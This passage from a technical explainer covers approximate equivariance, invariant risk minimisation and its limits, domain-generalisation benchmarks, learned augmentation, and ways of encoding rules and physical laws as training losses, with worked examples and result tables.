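| Benzene | 62.40 | 26.13 | 110.93 | 25.95 |
| Malonaldehyde | 13.64 | 18.45 | 13.65 | 13.59 |
| Naphthalene | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

REMUL had a lower error than the built-in symmetry on six of the eight molecules, but the ordinary network without any extra loss did about as well on most of them. The loss helped a lot only for malonaldehyde. The best penalty weight differed between molecules, and a weight near zero is nearly the same as ordinary training, so a well-chosen weight should rarely do much harm. Augmentation, which can't be turned down in this way, made the ordinary network worse on seven of the eight.

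A larger penalty weight reduced the equivariance error for all the molecules, but beyond a certain point it also made the predictions worse for most of them. Elhag and colleagues suggest that strict equivariance may not suit aspirin because its structure is asymmetric. But the laws of motion are the same for a rotated molecule, whatever its shape. Another possible explanation is that the test examples come from the same simulated trajectories as the training examples. If the molecules appear in similar orientations in both, handling unfamiliar orientations would barely improve the test results, even if it would help elsewhere.

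REMUL's clearest advantage is speed. With about 2.6 million weights each, GATr took ten times as long as a standard transformer to make a prediction. Training with even the slowest version of REMUL was about 2.5 times as fast as training GATr. These findings are consistent with those of Brehmer and colleagues. Their version of GATr performs about ten times as many operations per weight as a standard transformer, but they compared networks with equal computation, so their results already account for the difference.

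### Image models and the two kinds of error

In 2026, two studies reported gains on ImageNet from approximate equivariance. Lee and colleagues added their equivariance loss to MoCo-v3, a method that trains image networks on unlabelled pictures to be invariant to cropping, colour changes and similar alterations. They then trained a simple classifier on the resulting features. Its accuracy, averaged over three runs, was 69.28% with the added loss, up from 68.44% without it.

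The method also changes the augmentation of the training images, for instance by adding 90-degree rotations. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a control with the same augmentation but without the loss (λ = 0). It reached 68.82%, so the loss itself accounts for 0.46 points of the 0.84-point gain. This effect is small but probably real, since runs of the same method differed by less than 0.1 points. The method adds only 0.8% to the training computation.

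The gains were larger on tasks where position matters more. When the researchers used the features to locate objects in photographs, the standard detection score rose by 1.7 points. Accuracy on photographs with shifts, rotations and similar disturbances rose by 1.22 points.

They also varied the layer at which the loss applied, and measured how equivariant the network's final features were to rotation (a higher score means more equivariant):

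| Layer with the loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Rotation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.44 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 69.28 | 0.840 |
| 9 | 68.72 | 0.888 |
| 12 (last) | 68.18 | 0.924 |

Applying the loss to the last layer gave the most equivariant features but the lowest accuracy, below that of the network without the loss. A likely reason is that the last layer is used to recognize objects. Recognizing a dog doesn't require knowing which way up it is, so features that ignore orientation work well there, but the equivariance loss forces them to encode it. Earlier layers still have to represent where things are. Lee and colleagues also took two rival methods that had applied their equivariance losses to the last layer and moved those losses to layer 3, which raised accuracy by 0.56 and 0.68 points.

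*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* restricts the network's weights as an alternative to an invariance loss. The designer chooses a cut-off b, which controls how far each layer may break the symmetry. For image rotations, a layer's equivariance error, relative to the size of its slopes and of its input, is at most πb plus a remainder from the approximation. This bound holds for every input, which an invariance loss can't guarantee, but it applies to single linear layers rather than to a whole network.

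The researchers applied this restriction to networks that other teams had trained, then trained them further on ImageNet. For one vision transformer, accuracy rose from 81.67% to 82.28% on upright photographs and from 77.29% to 80.56% on photographs rotated by up to 30 degrees. The invariance error, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change under rotation, fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015.

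They also tested a method in which a separate equivariant network estimates a photograph's rotation and undoes it before classification. This gave the same invariance error of 0.0015, but its accuracy on upright photographs was 76.51%, almost six points lower. A plausible cause is that the separate network misjudged the rotation of some upright photographs and turned them. These comparisons did not include a network trained with an invariance loss, so they don't show whether restricting the weights works better than penalising the outputs.

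The same study also tested exact equivariance by having networks predict where pedestrians would walk next in five outdoor scenes, with rotated versions included in the test data. An exactly equivariant transformer had an equivariance error of zero but predicted less accurately than an ordinary transformer in four of the five scenes. The softly equivariant network had the lowest average error in all five. The exactly equivariant network also used a different kind of layer, so its errors may not all come from the symmetry. Still, pedestrians follow pavements and avoid walls, so directions in a particular street are not interchangeable.

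### When the symmetry is false or only approximate

Building in a symmetry that the task lacks can limit a network's accuracy, no matter how much data it learns from. Suppose a network has to classify handwritten digits, and every 9 is exactly an upside-down 6. If its architecture is invariant to half turns, it has to give a 6 and the matching 9 the same output, so it will misclassify one of them. If each digit makes up a tenth of the data, its accuracy can't exceed 90%.

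Augmentation that turns half of the images upside down has the same effect. The network then sees each of these shapes equally often with the label 6 and the label 9, so the best output for both is 0.5.

An invariance penalty does less damage. Let p be the output for a 6 and q the output for a 9. The total loss is

(p − 1)² + q² + λ(p − q)²

and it is smallest at p = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ) and q = λ/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 1, the outputs are 2/3 and 1/3. With λ = 10, they are about 0.52 and 0.48. The larger output always belongs to the 6, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates the digits, though with a large λ a small disturbance could reverse the answer.

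Measuring only the invariance error would hide this problem. Nordenfors and Flinth trained networks on digits, aiming for invariance to 90-degree rotations and therefore to half turns. Over 30 runs for each penalty coefficient, they recorded how far the weights were from being equivariant, but not how many digits the networks classified correctly. A network could score perfectly on this measure and still confuse 6 with 9. They did not test whether their method can give a lower test error than a built-in symmetry, and leave that to larger experiments.

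Elhag and colleagues found a similar problem when networks predicted body positions in recordings of people walking. With 200 training examples, a standard transformer had an error of 0.0521. GATr and the SE(3)-Transformer, which treat all directions in space as equivalent, both had errors above 0.1. They did worse because gravity makes a walking motion implausible if the walker is tipped sideways, though the walker can face any way. Augmentation with the same false symmetry gave an error of 0.0530, and REMUL gave the lowest, 0.0495. REMUL did best with a moderate penalty weight, as larger weights made the network more equivariant but less accurate.

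Designers can sometimes make an inexact symmetry exact instead of softening it. Gravity also makes up different from down for falling objects, but full rotational symmetry still helped Brehmer and colleagues. They gave the network the direction of gravity as an input and rotated it along with the scene, so the symmetry held exactly.

Often, though, designers can't identify or measure everything that breaks a symmetry. A soft penalty then has a statistical advantage, as the squares network illustrates. Its output is invariant to rotation only if a = b. Suppose the true difference between the weights, D = b − a, is 0.2, so the symmetry is only approximate. Suppose also that the labels are noisy, so an estimate of D from the labels alone has a typical error of 0.2, or an expected squared error of 0.04. Building in the symmetry sets D to zero, which also gives a squared error of 0.04.

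Now let D̂ be the estimate from the labels, and add a penalty:

(D − D̂)² + λD²

The minimum is at D = D̂/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, training halves the estimate. This also halves the true difference, which adds a squared error of 0.01, but it reduces the noise's squared error to 0.01. The total is 0.02, half the error of either alternative.

If the symmetry were exact, building it in would give no error here, while the penalty would leave an error of 0.01 from the noise. With ten times as much data, the labels alone would give an expected squared error of 0.004, while the built-in symmetry would still give 0.04. A penalty with λ = 1 would then be too strong and give 0.011, but λ = 0.1 would give 0.0036, slightly better than the labels alone. In this example, the best λ is the expected squared error of the label-only estimate divided by the square of the true difference. The best penalty is therefore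 weaker when there is more data or when the symmetry is violated more, but designers usually do not know the size of the violation in advance.

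## Can a network find the right invariances from data alone?

The methods described so far need a transformation that designers can write down, such as a rotation or a shift. Many changes that can cause a network to make errors have no simple formula, such as a hospital switching to a new scanner or a cow appearing on a beach instead of in a pasture. Researchers have tried two approaches to this problem. One uses training data grouped by source, such as hospital or camera, to find patterns that hold in every group. The other adjusts the transformations themselves during training. Neither works strictly from data alone, because designers must still supply the grouping or a set of possible transformations.

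### Invariant risk minimisation

Researchers usually shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that shuffling destroys useful information. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, compared with 90% from another. Pasture predicts cows well in both countries, but the strength of the link varies, which suggests it may fail elsewhere. Shuffling the two countries' pictures together hides this variation.

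Arjovsky and colleagues call each group of data an environment. Their aim is to find features of the input for which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. Enforcing this directly is difficult, because the program would have to solve a separate optimisation problem for each environment every time the features changed. They therefore use a penalty that is easier to compute. The program imagines multiplying the network's output f by a number w, and checks whether moving w slightly away from 1 would lower the loss in any environment. If it would, the current output is not the best for that environment. With Rₑ for the task loss in environment e, the training loss is

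sum over environments of [Rₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

They tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that recognised every digit would score only 75%. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in testing, because the network had mostly learned the colour. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in testing. A network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test, so the penalty gave most of the benefit of removing the colour by hand.

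Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce this task to a form simple enough to check by hand. The label, the digit group and the colour each take the value 1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. If the network outputs c times the colour, and s is the average product of colour and label, the slope in the penalty is c(c − s). Since s is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other, only c = 0 removes the penalty in both. If the network instead outputs c times the digit group, s becomes the average product of digit group and label, which is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 also removes the penalty.

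The penalty for using colour is small, however. With c = 0.7, the two slopes are −0.07 and 0.07, and their squares add up to about 0.01. The total task loss is 0.51 for the colour rule and 0.75 for the digit rule, so λ has to exceed about 25 before the digit rule has the lower combined loss.

### What the penalty can miss

Two environments were enough to expose one misleading feature, but *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that more misleading features generally require more environments. Suppose grass scores are 3 points higher in cow pictures than in camel pictures in one country, and 1 point higher in another. Fence scores are 1 point higher for cows in the first country and 3 points higher in the second. Each difference varies between the countries, but the sum of the two scores is always 4 points higher for cows. If the scores are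 equally noisy in both countries, a classifier that uses the sum looks perfectly invariant, even though it uses no information about the animal itself. A third country with different numbers would usually show that the sum varies too.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general version for data that are a linear mixture of stable and unstable features. If there are more environments than unstable features, the method finds the right predictor. Otherwise, the best solution under its objective relies on unstable features. Having too few environments seems much more likely in practice, because photographs have many features that could vary with the source, and data sets usually come from only a few sources. Arjovsky and colleagues had also found that their linear guarantee needed many environments, but hoped that two would often be enough.

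For non-linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained network everywhere else. Its penalty is extremely small when there are many unstable features. It fails on test data far from the training environments, just as an ordinarily trained network does, and it can do worse than chance if the unstable features' relationship to the label reverses. The proof shows that such predictors exist and score well under the objective, but not that gradient training will find one.

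Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which remains even with infinitely many environments. In their example, the digit group agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the colour agrees 80% or 75% of the time in training. Consider a network that outputs a times the digit group plus b times the colour. The slope in the penalty is then

(a² + b² − 0.8a) + bs(1.6a − 1)

Only the last term depends on s, the link between colour and label. Setting a = 0.625 makes that term zero for every s, and b ≈ 0.33 makes the rest zero. This network uses colour, yet its penalty is zero in every possible environment. It also has a lower training loss than the digit rule, so raising λ does not help.

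This happens because the practical penalty only checks whether rescaling the output would improve it. The original aim was stricter and required a given output to mean the same thing in every environment. When the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, this network has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the digit rule and about 0.3 for ordinary training. All three still classify every image the same way because the digit group has the largest weight in each, so the network's confidence is worse but its accuracy is unchanged. In the original coloured-digit task, the digits are less reliable and no value of b makes the slope zero in this way, which explains why the penalty worked there.

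Kamath and colleagues add that the method is very sensitive to sampling. A predictor that is exactly invariant across the underlying populations will usually look slightly different in two finite samples, so the penalty may apply to it too.

### Requiring gradients to agree

Environments can also guide training without an extra loss term. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) changes how gradients are combined during training. The paper compares the problem to learning chess from two second-hand puzzle books, one with arrows printed over the solutions and the other with handwritten answers. A student could solve every puzzle by learning to read both kinds of marks, but only learning chess helps with a third book. Ordinary training averages the gradients from all the data, so a pattern that helps in only one environment can still change the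 weights.

The AND-mask method computes a separate gradient for each environment and changes a weight only if enough of these gradients have the same sign. With ten environments and a threshold of 0.8, for instance, at least nine have to agree. If the gradients are pure noise, the expected squared size of the masked update shrinks exponentially with the number of environments, while that of the ordinary average shrinks only in inverse proportion to it.

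Parascandolo and colleagues tested the AND-mask on artificial data with two classes. Two of the input numbers placed each example on one of two interlocking spirals, which separate the classes in every environment but are hard to learn. Another 32 numbers formed a shortcut that was easy to learn and different in each environment. A single straight boundary on the shortcut numbers fitted all 32 training environments, but was useless in testing, where those numbers were random. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy. Invariant risk minimisation did not, and standard regularisers did no better than chance. Ordinary training began to use the spirals only when there were 1,024 environments.

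They also tried the mask on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, treating each one as its own environment. With random labels, a normally trained network memorised the training set, while a fairly low threshold prevented this. With the correct labels, the same thresholds did little harm. Nobody has to group the data for this, but the method relies on a strict idea of invariance. If some pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow, their gradients may conflict with the rest, and the network may start to discard the features of cows.

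The most realistic test used CoinRun, a video game whose levels differ in layout and appearance but share the same physics and goals. Networks learned to imitate an expert program from 1,000 game states in each of 64 levels, then were tested on 2,000 new levels. The training code processed one level at a time and kept a running average of each gradient's sign, because standard software sums gradients before a mask can compare them. After 1,024 trials of different settings for each method, the best runs with the mask had a lower test loss than the best runs without it. Designers without the test levels could not choose the best runs this way, so their results would probably be less favourable. Parascandolo and colleagues consider the AND-mask unlikely to be practical for every application.

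### DomainBed and later tests

These experiments used artificial shortcuts or a game. On real images, an advantage over ordinary training proved hard to find. The general problem is called domain generalisation, in which a network trains on several environments and then faces a new one. Settings such as λ are hard to choose because the designers have no data from the new environment to check them on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They built DomainBed, a test bed with seven data sets, nine methods and three such rules, to compare methods under the same conditions. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art across all the data sets.

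One of the standard data sets is PACS, which contains the same kinds of object as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) collects published accuracies for it. Each column gives the accuracy on a style that the network did not see in training:

| Method | Photo (%) | Art (%) | Cartoon (%) | Sketch (%) | Average (%) |
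|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.2 | 84.7 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 85.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 96.7 | 84.8 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 83.5 |
| CORAL | 97.5 | 88.3 | 80.0 | 78.8 | 86.2 |

CORAL, which makes the statistics of the network's features similar across environments, has a small advantage that comes mostly from the paintings. Invariant risk minimisation is two points worse than ordinary training.

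*Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) presents another method that works on gradients, and claims to beat the previous best result by 0.7 points on PACS and 1.8 points on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. But better ordinary training can produce gains at least as large. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) reports that ERM++, an improved version of ordinary training, scores 4.2 points higher than the standard version on PACS and 3.7 points higher on TerraIncognita. The gain on PACS is larger than the spread of averages in the table, so a new method's advantage means little unless its developers tuned the baseline equally well.

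Large pretrained networks such as CLIP, which learned from a huge number of captioned pictures, have changed the problem further. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a simple classifier trained on pooled data with features from a CLIP network averaged 95.0% on PACS. The study's own method gave the classifier information about the picture's style, which is nearly the opposite of seeking features that ignore style. This raised accuracy in most configurations, though the benefit was marginal for the largest networks.

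High scores from pretrained networks are hard to interpret because their training data may already have included cartoons and sketches like those in the tests. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that such leakage often compromises these tests and proposes harder ones. It also warns that forcing a pretrained network to ignore all differences between environments could make it lose useful features. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still treats DomainBed's result as pivotal and cites it as the reason for a similar study of networks that combine several kinds of input.

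### Learning the transformations

In the other approach, which doesn't need environments, designers choose a family of transformations, such as rotations or crops, and training determines how widely to apply them. But the training loss alone doesn't reward applying them. Under the earlier approximation for small transformations, augmentation with variance σ² adds σ²(t·∇f)² to the loss, where t·∇f is the slope of the output along the transformation. If training can adjust σ as well as the network's weights, it can remove this term by setting σ to zero, which means no augmentation.

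Miao, Rainforth and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances*, therefore add a reward for variety. Their measure of variety is entropy, which is higher when the program spreads its choices over a wider range of transformations. The loss for each example becomes

task loss on the transformed input − λ × entropy of the transformations

For a single transformation, the entropy is log σ plus a constant. Minimising σ²(t·∇f)² − λ log σ over σ gives σ² = λ/(2(t·∇f)²), so the program applies large transformations where the output hardly changes and small ones where it changes a lot. The network can also lower the total by making its output less sensitive to the transformation, which allows a larger σ for the same penalty. The entropy reward therefore pushes the network towards invariance, which the task loss alone does not do.

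An earlier method, Augerino, used a similar reward but learned one range of transformations for all inputs. Miao and colleagues point out that the right range can depend on the input. A leaf changed from yellow to green is still a leaf, but the same change turns a lemon into a lime. Their method, InstaAug, uses a small additional network to choose the range for each input. InstaAug also adjusts λ during training, raising it when the average entropy falls below a lower limit and reducing it when the entropy exceeds an upper limit. λ has to be small early on because the classifier is still too weak to handle large changes.

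A simple test used pictures of two cartoon characters, each either upright or upside down, with a random tilt of up to 45 degrees. The network had to classify each picture by character and by whether it was upright or upside down. An upright picture that already leans 30 degrees to the right can turn another 60 degrees to the right, or 120 degrees to the left, before it is closer to upside down. A symmetric range that keeps the label correct for every picture can extend only 45 degrees each way. InstaAug learned nearly the full range for each picture, while Augerino learned only part of it.

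On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, accuracy was 55.1% without augmentation, 64.5% with random crops of carefully tuned sizes, and 66.0% with crops learned by InstaAug. Most of the benefit therefore came from cropping itself, which people already knew to be useful. When InstaAug had to use the same crops for every picture, it reached 63.2%, less than the tuned random crops. The entropy reward also wasn't enough by itself to keep the crops varied. With a simpler description of the possible crops, training got stuck with little variety, and accuracy was only 55.4%.

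A test with photographs of food textures comes closer to the problem of new environments. The networks were trained on pictures taken under one kind of light and tested under 46 lighting conditions. Accuracy was 72.9% without augmentation, 80.0% with random colour changes and 81.1% with InstaAug. When the training pictures covered eight randomly chosen lighting conditions, random colour changes no longer helped (87.3%, against 87.8% without them), but InstaAug reached 89.6%.

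InstaAug can find only invariances to the transformations it is given, and it selects them using the training labels. That could be a problem if the labels correlate with a shortcut. In the earlier example of stars and moons, a network that has learned to classify by position will make mistakes when a shift moves a star into the moons' usual corner. Training can reduce the resulting loss either by getting the network to use shape or by making the shifts smaller. The entropy reward favours using shape, but if it is too weak, training may settle on small shifts and leave the shortcut in place.

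## How can rules and physical laws be turned into a loss?

A loss can also measure how far a network's outputs are from obeying a partial specification, such as the bank's expectation that default risk falls as salary rises, or the physical law that the height of a thrown ball traces a parabola over time. This often requires no labels, so training can use unlabelled data. However, outputs can obey a rule and still be wrong, and designers of these losses have to deal with that.

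### Inequalities, ranges and sets of answers

Abu-Mostafa's monotonicity hint uses pairs of inputs, x and x′, for which the correct output for x is no higher than the correct output for x′. The loss for a pair is

(f(x) − f(x′))² if f(x) > f(x′), and 0 otherwise

Suppose two credit card applicants differ only in salary, and the network gives the better-paid one a default probability of 0.3 and the other 0.2. The order is wrong, so the loss is 0.01. If the order were right, the loss would be zero whatever the size of the difference.

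A range hint applies when the correct output for x lies between two known numbers, a and b. The loss is (f(x) − a)² if the network's output f(x) is below a, (f(x) − b)² if it is above b, and zero in between.

*Monotonicity Hints* tested the first kind of hint on records of 666 credit card applicants, with six numerical features each. The meanings of the features were confidential, so the researchers didn't know which ones should raise the risk of default. They assumed that each feature pushes the risk in one direction only, and read the directions off a linear model trained on the same records. They then generated 500 pairs of inputs per feature and set λ to 5,000 without tuning it. These are the average errors over 200 random splits of the data:

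| Method | Training error (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 22.7 | 23.7 |
| Network | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| Network, stopped early | 18.8 | 23.4 |
| Network with hint | 18.7 | 21.8 |

Without the hint, the network fitted the training records more closely but did worse than a linear model on new ones. Using the hint worked better than early stopping, which halts training when the error on held-out examples is lowest. A second task, using five blood tests to predict how much patients drink, gave a similar result. Since the directions came from the training data, the only outside knowledge in these experiments was that each feature has a consistent direction.

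Sometimes the possible answers form a set instead of a range. For example, an annotator might label a photograph "flower" when the network has to name the species. Cabannes, Rudi and Bach (2020), in *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss*, compute the ordinary loss for every answer in the set and keep the lowest. With squared error and an interval of possible answers, this infimum loss is the same as the range hint.

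Averaging the loss over all the labels an annotation allows can favour a wrong answer. Suppose a garment's true size is "large", and the loss is 1 for being one size off and 2 for being two sizes off. Five out of eight annotations allow "small", "medium" and "large". The other three are "large", "medium or large" and "small or large". The average loss is 0.73 for "medium" and 0.81 for "large", so the network should learn to answer "medium", which is never more than one size off. The infimum loss is 0 for "large", because every annotation allows it, and 0.25 for "medium".

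Cabannes and colleagues prove that the infimum loss recovers the right function if the annotations for each input share exactly one answer, the correct one. If every annotation also allowed "medium", the loss could not separate the two sizes. In their tests on real data, the infimum and average losses performed equally well when the extra candidates were spread evenly over the labels, but the infimum loss did better when only the most common label was ambiguous. The difference is easiest to see when a sensor records a signal's size but not its sign. If the signal is between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, the average loss favours 0, which is outside both ranges.

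### Learning heights without labels

A physical law can connect several outputs. In Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, a network learns to estimate the height of a thrown pillow from video without ever seeing a correct height. If air resistance is negligible, the height after t seconds is

y₀ + v₀t − ½ × 9.8t²

The starting height y₀ and starting speed v₀ vary from throw to throw, but the last term is always the same. For each group of five successive frames, the program computes the loss in four steps:

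1. The network predicts a height from each frame separately.
2. The program subtracts the gravity term, which should leave heights on a straight line.
3. It fits the best straight line to the result and adds the gravity term back, which gives the closest parabola with the right curvature.
4. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the predictions and this parabola.

Suppose three frames are one second apart and the acceleration is rounded to 10 m/s², so the gravity terms are 0, −5 and −20. Subtracting these from predictions of 0, 15 and 20 metres gives 0, 20 and 40, which lie on a line, so the loss is zero. A network that always predicts 10 metres gets 10, 15 and 30, which do not lie on a line. Its loss is about 6.7, so collapsing to a constant output doesn't minimise the loss. Adding 7 metres to every prediction leaves the loss unchanged, so the network can learn heights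 only up to a constant.

The network receives one frame at a time, with no information about when it was taken, so its outputs can form a parabola only if they track something in the picture that moves like one. Stewart and Ermon trained it on 602 images from 65 throws. On new images, its predictions had a correlation of 90.1% with heights that the researchers marked by hand. A network trained on the marked heights reached 94.5%, though its task was slightly easier because it didn't have to allow for the distance from the camera. The formula printed in the paper lacks the factor ½. If the program also lacked it, the predicted heights would be twice as large as they should be, but the correlation would not reveal this because it does not depend on scale.

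### Excluding trivial solutions

Stewart and Ermon next tracked a person walking at constant speed. Without gravity, the loss requires only that the predicted positions lie on a straight line. A constant prediction satisfies this requirement, and in their experiments the network always learned one. They therefore added a reward for a large spread of predictions within each sequence and a penalty for predictions outside the range from 0 to 10. Without the penalty, scaling up the predictions would increase the reward without limit.

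The resulting predictions had a 95.4% correlation with the true positions, compared with 80.5% for a network trained on labels, which had overfitted the 11 available recordings. But the test was lenient because it used the second halves of the same recordings, and the researchers fitted the scale and offset of the predictions separately for each recording.

Their last task used a logical rule. Images contained up to four video-game characters, and Mario was present whenever Peach was. Two networks had to learn to detect Peach and Mario from this rule alone. Answering "yes" to both for every image satisfies the rule, so the researchers added three terms to the loss. The first favoured the same answers after an image was reflected, the second favoured answers that varied between images, and the third favoured equal use of the three permitted combinations (neither, Mario alone, and both).

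These terms still allowed a wrong solution, in which the Mario network answered "yes" when both characters were absent and "no" when Mario was alone. This swaps two permitted combinations, so all the losses stay the same. The researchers excluded it by making each network rely on a single small region of the image, because no single region shows that both characters are absent. The networks then classified all 128 test images correctly. Removing any of the three terms made training fail. The method reduces labelling, but designers have to find and exclude the trivial solutions, and they may need some labels to notice them.

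### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed neural network uses a law to solve an equation instead of to interpret pictures. Its input is a time or a position, and its output is the quantity that the equation describes. For a falling ball, f(t) is the height at time t, and the loss is

average of (f″(t) + 9.8)² + λ[(f(0) − y₀)² + (f′(0) − v₀)²]

The first term checks the network's acceleration, f″, at a sample of times. The other terms supply the starting height and speed, which the law does not determine. If the loss is zero at all times, the network gives the exact trajectory.

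In practice, training stops at a small positive loss, which does not guarantee an accurate solution. For example, if a population u, measured as a fraction of its maximum, starts at 0.01 and grows according to u′ = u(1 − u), it reaches 0.995 by time 10. A network that always outputs 0 satisfies the equation exactly, because an empty population doesn't grow. It is penalized only for its error at the start, where the squared difference is 0.0001. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.0001, although the network's error at time 10 is 0.995. A much larger λ would raise the loss enough to reveal the problem.

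Training can also be extremely slow, even when the network can represent the solution. Suppose the equation specifies the second derivative of a curve, and the network builds the curve from ten sine waves, sin(x) to sin(10x), with adjustable heights. Differentiating sin(10x) twice multiplies it by −100, so an error in its height adds 10,000 times as much to the squared loss as the same error in the height of sin(x). Plain gradient descent has to take steps small enough to keep the error in sin(10x) from growing. At the largest safe step, the error in sin(x) shrinks by only 0.02% per step and takes about 3,500 steps to halve. Better optimisers reduce the problem, but the loss is much harder to minimise than an ordinary squared error on the curve itself.

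### The probability that a rule holds

Logical rules pose a different problem, because a rule is either true or false and gradient training needs a quantity that varies smoothly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each output of the network as the probability that one statement is true, and assume that the statements are independent. Their semantic loss is

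−log(probability that the rule holds)

Take the rule that exactly one of three statements is true, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The rule holds in three cases:

- only the first is true: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336
- only the second is true: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096
- only the third is true: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056

The total is 0.488, and the loss is −log 0.488 = 0.717. Raising the first probability by 0.01 increases the probability that the rule holds by 0.0018, while raising the second or third by 0.01 decreases it by 0.0024 or 0.0026 respectively. Training therefore raises the first probability, which is already the highest, and lowers the other two. It would do the same if the second statement were the true one, because the rule doesn't specify which statement is true.

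This is useful when that answer is usually right. With labels for only 100 handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, Xu and colleagues raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% by adding the exactly-one rule. Much of this gain comes from making predictions more confident, since an older loss that rewards only confidence reached 96.3%. On small pictures of clothing, again with 100 labels, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 86.7%. When every training example had a label, the rule made almost no difference because the trained network already satisfied it. Xu and colleagues caution that the method depends on the underlying network being good enough.

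Other experiments tested rules that are hard for a network to learn from labels. One network had to find the shortest path across a four-by-four grid with some edges missing, by predicting whether each edge belongs to the path. Another had to predict how people rank four types of sushi from their ranking of six others.

| Task and training | Whole answer correct (%) | Single outputs correct (%) | Rule satisfied (%) |
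|---|---|---|---|
| Path, labels only | 5.6 | 85.9 | 7.0 |
| Path, with semantic loss | 28.5 | 83.1 | 69.9 |
| Sushi, labels only | 1.0 | 75.8 | 2.7 |
| Sushi, with semantic loss | 13.6 | 72.4 | 55.3 |

The semantic loss slightly reduced the accuracy of individual outputs but made whole answers correct far more often. Most of the valid paths were still wrong, because a path can be valid without being the shortest.

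Adding up the permitted cases one by one is impractical for such rules. A grid of 16 points has 24 edges and therefore almost 17 million possible outputs. Xu and colleagues first convert the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that shares work between cases. The program can then compute the loss and its gradient in time proportional to the circuit's size. For some rules, however, finding a circuit is too hard.

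The semantic loss adds up the probabilities of all permitted answers, whereas the infimum loss uses only the permitted answer with the lowest loss. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the label is "one of the first two". The probability of a permitted answer is 0.8, so the semantic loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22. The infimum loss, with cross-entropy as the ordinary loss, is −log 0.5 = 0.69. The infimum loss falls to zero only when the classifier gives all its probability to one of the two candidates, but the semantic loss is zero however that probability is divided between them.

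### Fuzzy truth values

Another way to make a rule smooth is to replace its logical words with arithmetic. Fuzzy logics give every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. In the Łukasiewicz version, "not a" is 1 − a, "a or b" is a + b with a maximum of 1, and "a and b" is a + b − 1 with a minimum of 0. This takes little compute, even for long rules, but logically equivalent versions of a rule can give different results.

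The exactly-one rule shows how large this effect can be. One way to write it is "at least one statement is true, and in every pair at least one is false". With the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, each part has a truth value of 1, so the whole rule also has a truth value of 1 and provides no training signal. Another way to write it is "only the first is true, or only the second, or only the third". These parts have truth values of 0.1, 0 and 0, so the whole rule has a truth value of 0.1. The semantic loss is 0.717 for both versions because they permit the same cases.

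Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried two fuzzy versions of the rule on the digits. One always equaled 1, and the other differed from 1 by less than 0.01, so neither gave a usable training signal.

DL2, a logic designed for training neural networks, measures violation on a scale from zero upwards. If one score has to be higher than another, the loss is the shortfall, or zero once the order is right. The gradient then vanishes too, which may leave the network barely obeying the rule. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, introduce a logic, QLL, whose losses become negative when a rule holds with room to spare, so training continues to widen the margin. For rules joined by "and", QLL uses a smooth version of the maximum:

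(1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

Here a and b are the losses of the two rules, and a larger p brings the result closer to the plain maximum. With p = 5 and losses of 0.2 and 0, the rule with the larger loss gets 73% of the gradient and the other rule gets 27%, whereas a plain maximum would give the first rule all of it.

### Accuracy and rule violations

Flinkow and colleagues compared QLL with DL2, four fuzzy logics and a logic derived from Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which also continues to reward a rule after it holds. The rules had to hold for every image within a small distance of a given one. During training, the program followed the gradient of the rule's loss to find the worst violation near each image, then adjusted the network to reduce it.

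They measured obedience in two ways. An attack searched for violations near each test image, much as in training. For a random sample of test images, a verification program tried to prove that no violation existed, and gave up after 30 seconds. In one test, a network classifying clothing had to score an item's true class above every class of footwear, and vice versa. In the other, the true class of a digit had to keep the highest score. These are averages over five runs:

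| Rule and training | Accuracy (%) | No violation found by attack (%) | Proved to obey (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
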